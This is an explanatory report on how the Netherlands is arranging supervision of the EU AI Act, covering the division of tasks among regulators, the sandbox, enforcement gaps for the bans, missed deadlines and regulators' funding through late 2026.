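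Because the energy supplier is not a financial institution, the AP would supervise its scoring system under the AI Act and its use of personal data under the GDPR, through the two separate parts of its organisation. If the applicant suspected discrimination and went to the Institute for Human Rights, the institute would request the documents through DNB in the bank's case and through the AP in the energy supplier's.

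A lender with an AFM licence would come under the AFM instead. About 85 consumer credit providers and 60 mortgage providers hold one. Three authorities could therefore apply the same requirements to the same software. The AFM warned that it and DNB must agree on when a system counts as AI or as high-risk, and said the same need for consistency applied to the AP and the RDI.

If a separate software company developed the score, the ministerial regulation would also have to specify who supervised that company. The 2024 advice suggested that the AP supervise credit scores developed outside the financial sector. The AP could then order the developer to fix the software, while DNB dealt with the bank that used it.

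The AFM objected to the division by licence. Dutch financial supervision is normally divided by type of risk. DNB looks at the financial soundness of institutions, and the AFM at how they treat customers. The AFM argued that the AI Act mainly protects individuals, which fits its task, and wanted both supervisors to enforce the prohibitions and high-risk rules, each from its own perspective. That would bring more knowledge of consumer protection to the supervision of banks' credit scores. It would also put two authorities on the same scoring system, which would make their cooperation more important.

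### Where the cabinet departed from the 2024 advice

The left-wing PRO asked where the cabinet had departed from the regulators' advice, why, and whether the regulators could support the result. The following answer to the first question is based on a comparison with the letters of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI.

| Subject | Advice of 2023–2024 | Proposal of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products, critical infrastructure and most of Annex III | Five product regulators; RDI and ILT; AP | Same |
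| Courts | AP, with a reservation about judicial independence | Two supervisors from within the judiciary |
| Prohibitions at financial institutions | AFM for manipulation and exploitation, AP for the rest | Same in the letter; the draft also names DNB |
| Transparency at financial institutions | AFM and DNB | Same in the letter; the draft names only the AFM |
| Product cases that cross domains | RDI takes up the case and receives the powers to do so | No such power for the RDI |
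| Assessors that work only under the AI Act | RDI | Minister of Economic Affairs, for biometrics only |
| Cooperation agreement | Open to all regulators involved, with rules for disagreements | Compulsory for national authorities; no required rules for disagreements |
| Secretariat for the European AI Board | Run by the AP and the RDI, with a legal basis | No specific provision |
| Sandbox projects | One authority leads each project | No general rule on who leads |

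The differences in financial supervision may be drafting errors or late changes. In its feasibility test, which followed the draft, the AFM expected to be the only supervisor of transparency at banks, insurers and pension funds.

The RDI's lack of power to take over cases matters more. Under the draft, it could bring the regulators together and offer expertise. But if the NVWA and the labour inspectorate each considered a case about, say, protective equipment to be the other's responsibility, the RDI could not take it over.

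The sectoral inspectorates also got less say in market surveillance priorities than the regulators had proposed. Aerdts wrote that cooperation agreements with the inspectorates would be an obvious step, but the draft gives them no right to be consulted.

### The sandbox

The market surveillance authorities would set up one sandbox for all sectors. Van den Bosch counted eight participating authorities, which matches the ten authorities minus the two judicial supervisors. They would give legal and technical advice, and would also learn about new systems and the problems developers encounter.

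The authority that would later supervise a system would also handle its sandbox application. If several authorities were competent, each could admit the project after informing the others. An authority could limit its sandbox capacity and would have to reject applications beyond that limit. If a company wanted to reuse personal data under the AI Act's special rules for sandboxes, the AP would first advise on whether it met the conditions.

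D66 asked how start-ups and research institutions with little legal expertise would get access. The draft leaves the selection criteria and any fees to a ministerial regulation, and the fees could vary by participant. JA21 asked which safeguards would protect fundamental rights and safety during experiments. The main safeguard is that the AI Act's rules continue to apply. Participants also remain liable for damage, although the AI Act protects them from its fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulators' guidance in good faith.

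The VVD asked how one sandbox could serve both online companies and sectors that work on land, on water and in the air. It also asked where a physical sandbox would be, why the cabinet did not want more than one, and whether the whole country could become a sandbox. The Dutch sandbox would mainly be an advisory service, rather than the place for freer experimentation implied by these questions. It would need no test site, and extending it to the whole country would not exempt anyone from the rules. The AI Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests outside the sandbox, and the draft would let the authorities attach conditions when they approve such tests.

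## The prohibitions, the missed deadlines and the money

The first bans in Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025, when no Dutch regulator could yet enforce them under the AI Act. Parliament had begun asking about the bans the previous autumn, starting with the government's own systems.

### Banned systems inside the government

In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published an overview of AI in central government. It found no systems that posed an unacceptable risk, but the Digital Affairs committee of the Tweede Kamer asked how the government would make sure of this before February. State Secretary Szabó of the Interior, who was responsible for digitalisation, replied on 8 November (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024).

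The committee asked how Szabó would ensure that every ministry knew which of its algorithms came under the Act and adapted or stopped unlawful systems in time. He replied that each organisation was responsible for classifying its own systems. The government offered guides, webinars and a consultation hour, and its chief information officer (CIO Rijk) was asking the ministries to report prohibited practices. Szabó expected their replies at the end of January 2025, a few days before the bans took effect.

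The committee also asked whether Szabó could force a ministry to switch off an undesirable system. He answered that regulators would check compliance with the Act once the government had organised supervision, and that he could monitor and coordinate in the meantime. He therefore depended on the ministries' cooperation.

In February 2025, members of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA on the Digitalisation committee of the Eerste Kamer, the senate, asked whether Szabó could rule out that public bodies were using harmful AI, knowingly or unknowingly. He replied on 6 May that he could not give absolute certainty, but that the inventory in central government had found no prohibited systems (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2025).

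That finding depends on how well the ministries knew their own systems. The senators quoted the Court of Audit's conclusion that organisations had made no risk assessment for more than half of the AI systems they reported, including a third of the high-risk ones. The court's overview also relied on self-assessments, which the ministries had to complete quickly. A ministry could have missed a banned use because nobody had assessed the system.

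The inventory also left out municipalities. Szabó encouraged other public bodies to list their own AI systems, but he could not report what they had found. Some members already distrusted government algorithms. In an April 2024 debate, Six Dijkstra of the centrist NSC said that the tax administration, the benefits agency UWV, the student finance agency DUO and the municipality of Rotterdam had all used unlawful or discriminatory algorithms to detect fraud (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2024). The AI Act does not necessarily ban these practices. According to Six Dijkstra, they had continued despite internal warnings.

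### What regulators can do without the implementing act

In June 2026, PRO asked the government about the untargeted scraping of facial images. In the questions published by the Tweede Kamer, it wrote that Meta did this on a large scale despite the ban. It asked what the AI Act would change and who could intervene.

The ban is narrower than PRO's question suggests. It covers AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage. PRO cited a 2024 article in *The Guardian* about Meta's AI and its users' photos and posts, but using photos to train an AI model does not necessarily involve a facial recognition database.

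A clearer example would be a Dutch company that copies millions of faces from social media and sells a search engine that identifies strangers from a photo. Because the AI Act applies directly, this company has been breaking the law since February 2025. There are still several ways to act against it:

- The AP can investigate under the GDPR, because the company processes personal data. It can order the company to stop and impose a GDPR fine.
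- Other regulators can use the powers they already have. The consumer authority, the ACM, could intervene if the company used algorithms to mislead consumers.
- People or companies that suffer damage can go to a civil court. Szabó told the Digital Affairs committee in November 2024 that breaking one of the bans counts as a tort (onrechtmatige daad).

A civil case is difficult for an individual, who has to find out that the database contains their face and then show that this harmed them. The AP is in a better position, but it can use only the GDPR. It cannot use the AI Act to demand the system's technical documentation, order the company to take it off the market or impose a fine. Szabó wrote that regulators could use such powers only once the implementing act was in force. The AFM likewise said in June 2026 that it cannot supervise the bans until the government has formally designated it.

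The Dutch act would probably change less for Meta itself, because the AI Office now supervises AI that is part of very large platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The Irish data protection authority normally leads GDPR cases against Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland.

The GDPR substitutes relatively well in the scraping example, since collecting faces always involves personal data. Existing law is a weaker substitute for other rules. In the letter that the Tweede Kamer published in April 2026, Aerdts noted that manipulation often, but not always, involves personal data. A municipality that doesn't tell residents they are talking to a chatbot may break the AI Act's transparency duties without breaking the GDPR, and the ACM's consumer rules are unlikely to cover a public service.

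The enforcement gap also grew in 2026, when the transparency duties and the omnibus's new bans began to apply.

### The August 2025 deadline

The government knew early on that it would miss the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for designating regulators. In November 2024, when the Digital Affairs committee asked whether supervision would be ready in time for the bans, Szabó replied that the legislation would probably not be finished even by August. Many ministries and regulators had to take part because AI affects many sectors and existing laws, and the bill also had to go through compulsory consultations and tests. The Netherlands had unsuccessfully asked for longer deadlines during the EU negotiations.

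Szabó wrote this a day after the AP and the RDI sent their final advice. He said the cabinet wanted to decide on the structure as soon as possible so that the regulators could prepare. The deadline passed without a decision. On 29 September 2025 the government promised to inform the house, and Aerdts's letter came almost seven months later.

In the letter, Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had chosen to design the system carefully, considering how the regulators wanted to work in practice, and had "accepted the consequence" that the act would come into force late. She added that the omnibus would probably postpone some of the rules.

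There is a reasonable case for this. Ten authorities have to work together under the act, and a poor division of powers could lead to disputes with companies and between regulators. The omnibus changed the division of work with the AI Office and postponed the high-risk rules, so an act passed in 2025 would have needed amending. But the omnibus did not move the designation deadline or the original bans. The cabinet adopted most of the regulators' advice and still took 17 months to publish a draft. It could have tried to appoint an authority for the bans first, as the AP and the RDI had urged in 2024.

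PRO regretted the delay and described it as part of a pattern of late digital legislation. In June 2026, it asked what "accepted the consequence" meant and how the government would bridge the period before the act. Other groups on the Digital Affairs committee asked about specific effects:

- The VVD asked whether the European Commission might start infringement proceedings, and whether other member states were late too.
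- D66 and the CDA asked how companies and citizens would know where they stood while the Act already applied but supervision was incomplete.
- JA21 asked which powers regulators could use in the meantime, and how the government would prevent a shortfall in enforcement.

An early version of the Tweede Kamer committee's report, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, leaves the date of the government's reply blank. The later version contains the questions but still no answers. Szabó's 2024 letter does answer much of JA21's question about powers, since he explains there that regulators must wait for the act and that injured parties can go to court.

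The Commission can open infringement proceedings by formally asking a member state to explain why it has not met an obligation, and can eventually take it to the EU's Court of Justice. This process often takes years. Other countries are also late, which makes the Dutch delay less unusual but does not protect the Netherlands from proceedings.

The VVD also asked whether the Dutch sandbox would be ready by August 2026. The omnibus settled the question by giving member states an extra year.

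### Where the bill stands

The draft still had several steps to go when the public consultation ended on 1 June 2026. Aerdts described them as follows:

1. The cabinet revises the draft, using the consultation responses and the results of the compulsory tests. These include feasibility tests by the intended market surveillance authorities, advice from the AP on the legislation and a review of the burden on companies.
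2. The Council of State, which advises the government on all bills, gives its opinion.
3. The cabinet responds to that opinion and makes sure that the bill is fully funded. Only then can it submit the bill to the Tweede Kamer.
4. The Tweede Kamer and the Eerste Kamer debate and approve the bill.
5. The government publishes the act and brings it into force. The authorities then receive their powers.

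The funding condition best indicates where the bill stood at the end of the year. On 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini noted in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026) that the government had not yet reserved money for the authorities from 2028. If that was correct, the bill did not yet meet Aerdts's own condition for submission. Even with the money reserved, both chambers would still have had to approve the bill. In early December 2026, the Netherlands therefore still had no authority with enforcement powers under the AI Act.

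The cabinet cannot submit the bill until it finds the money, and the regulators cannot use the new powers until the bill becomes law.

### What supervision would cost

Members had asked about capacity well before the draft appeared. In the April 2024 debate, held by the Digital Affairs and Finance committees, Valize of the radical-right PVV asked whether the DCA had enough staff for its existing tasks and what the new EU laws would add to them. He said the department's budget would rise to €3.6 million a year after 2024 and assumed this was enough, but he worried about finding staff. Six Dijkstra said he preferred a strong, well-equipped AP with real powers to expensive outside consultants.

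By June 2026, members were worried about the regulators' funding and staffing. D66 asked whether the regulators had enough technical expertise and whether the government would invest in recruiting specialists. JA21 pointed out that such specialists were scarce. PRO asked how regulators that had hardly dealt with AI would build up their knowledge. The CDA asked how the government would avoid giving regulators legal tasks they lacked the money or staff to carry out.

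In its feasibility test of 11 June 2026, the AFM considered its tasks workable if the government met several conditions on cooperation, confidentiality and funding. It had budgeted for the equivalent of four full-time employees from 2025 to 2028. It now considered that too low, but did not specify how many more it needed.

The AFM would have to supervise about 6,600 companies with an AFM licence, plus about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds licensed by DNB. About 6,300 of the AFM's licence holders are advisers and intermediaries, many of which may never use a high-risk system. The AFM did not know exactly how many of its companies did anything covered by the AI Act, and it based its staffing estimate on a few exploratory investigations.

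Part of the work would also be new to the AFM. Checking a credit model for bias and explainability requires different expertise from its current supervision of financial products. The AFM would need a reporting point for serious AI incidents, but could not yet estimate the IT costs. It might also have to approve some companies' test plans in advance. It wanted to review all these costs in the third quarter of 2027, shortly before the high-risk rules start.

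Even so, the AFM expected to absorb the extra staff within its existing multi-year budget, an example of the "reprioritisation within existing resources" that Aerdts mentioned in April as an alternative to extra money. The example is harder to apply to the AP, because the AFM passes costs on to the financial sector and would receive a limited set of tasks, while the AP depends on the national budget and would take on far more.

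### The AP's shrinking budget

The national budget published in September 2026 gives the AP €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*). This cut is smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but larger cuts follow from 2028, and the budget falls to €49.4 million in 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million.

The €100 million is the AP's own estimate, and a regulator has an interest in asking for more money. The figure also covers the AP's many tasks outside the AI Act. But the AP was already struggling to handle privacy complaints on time, and data breach reports took up much of its capacity. Sandra Molenaar, director of the consumer organisation Consumentenbond, called the cuts incomprehensible and said the rise of AI required a stronger regulator.

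PRO had made a similar point in June. It thought that without enough money the AP would have to choose between its tasks, and asked the government to promise that this would not happen. D66 asked whether the government agreed that existing supervision must not suffer.

Aerdts's letter does not rule this out. She wrote that the regulators must be able to carry out their new tasks adequately, which could mean extra money or a change in priorities. The argument for changing priorities is that the new work partly overlaps with the old. For example, an AP investigation into a discriminatory benefits algorithm could use knowledge from earlier GDPR cases. Regulators also face political pressure to limit their growth. In *Antwoord op vragen het lid Kisteman*, from October 2026, State Secretary Van der Burg (2026) answered questions about a news report that regulators' staff had grown by 60% in fifteen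 years. Kisteman had asked for staff numbers at each regulator, including external hires.

The overlap would save the AP less than it might seem, because the AP would have to keep its AI Act staff separate and could not let a GDPR investigator spend half the week on the AI Act. If the AP had to pay for the new department out of a falling budget, it would probably have to cut its privacy work, which would weaken the GDPR enforcement that currently fills part of the gap under the AI Act.

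### The motion of November 2026

The Digital Affairs committee had a chance to discuss this on 30 September 2026, when the agenda covered both the government's digitalisation and supervision. Reijner (2026) reported in *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken* that the members hardly discussed supervision and mostly talked about the government's dependence on suppliers such as Microsoft. Reijner also reported that the two state secretaries had no extra money available.

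El Boujdaini (D66) returned to the subject during the debate on the Ministry of Economic Affairs' 2027 budget. She tabled the motion of 17 November, which replaced an earlier version, with Zwinkels and Kathmann. They cited the resources requirement in Article 70(3) and asked the government to list what supervision of the AI Act requires and to inform the house before the 2027 spring budget memorandum (Voorjaarsnota).

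The motion asks for information, not extra money. Aerdts had said in April that the regulators were already collecting that information. The published text does not include the government's response or the result of a vote. If the house adopted the motion and the government carried it out, members would at least have an estimate before the next major budget decisions.

The year 2028 matters because it will be the first full year of the high-risk rules for Annex III, which start in December 2027 and account for much of the AP's new work. If the cabinet waits until the spring memorandum to arrange the funding, both chambers will have only about half a year to pass the act before the rules start. The authorities will also have to recruit and train specialists in that time, possibly before they know their final budgets.
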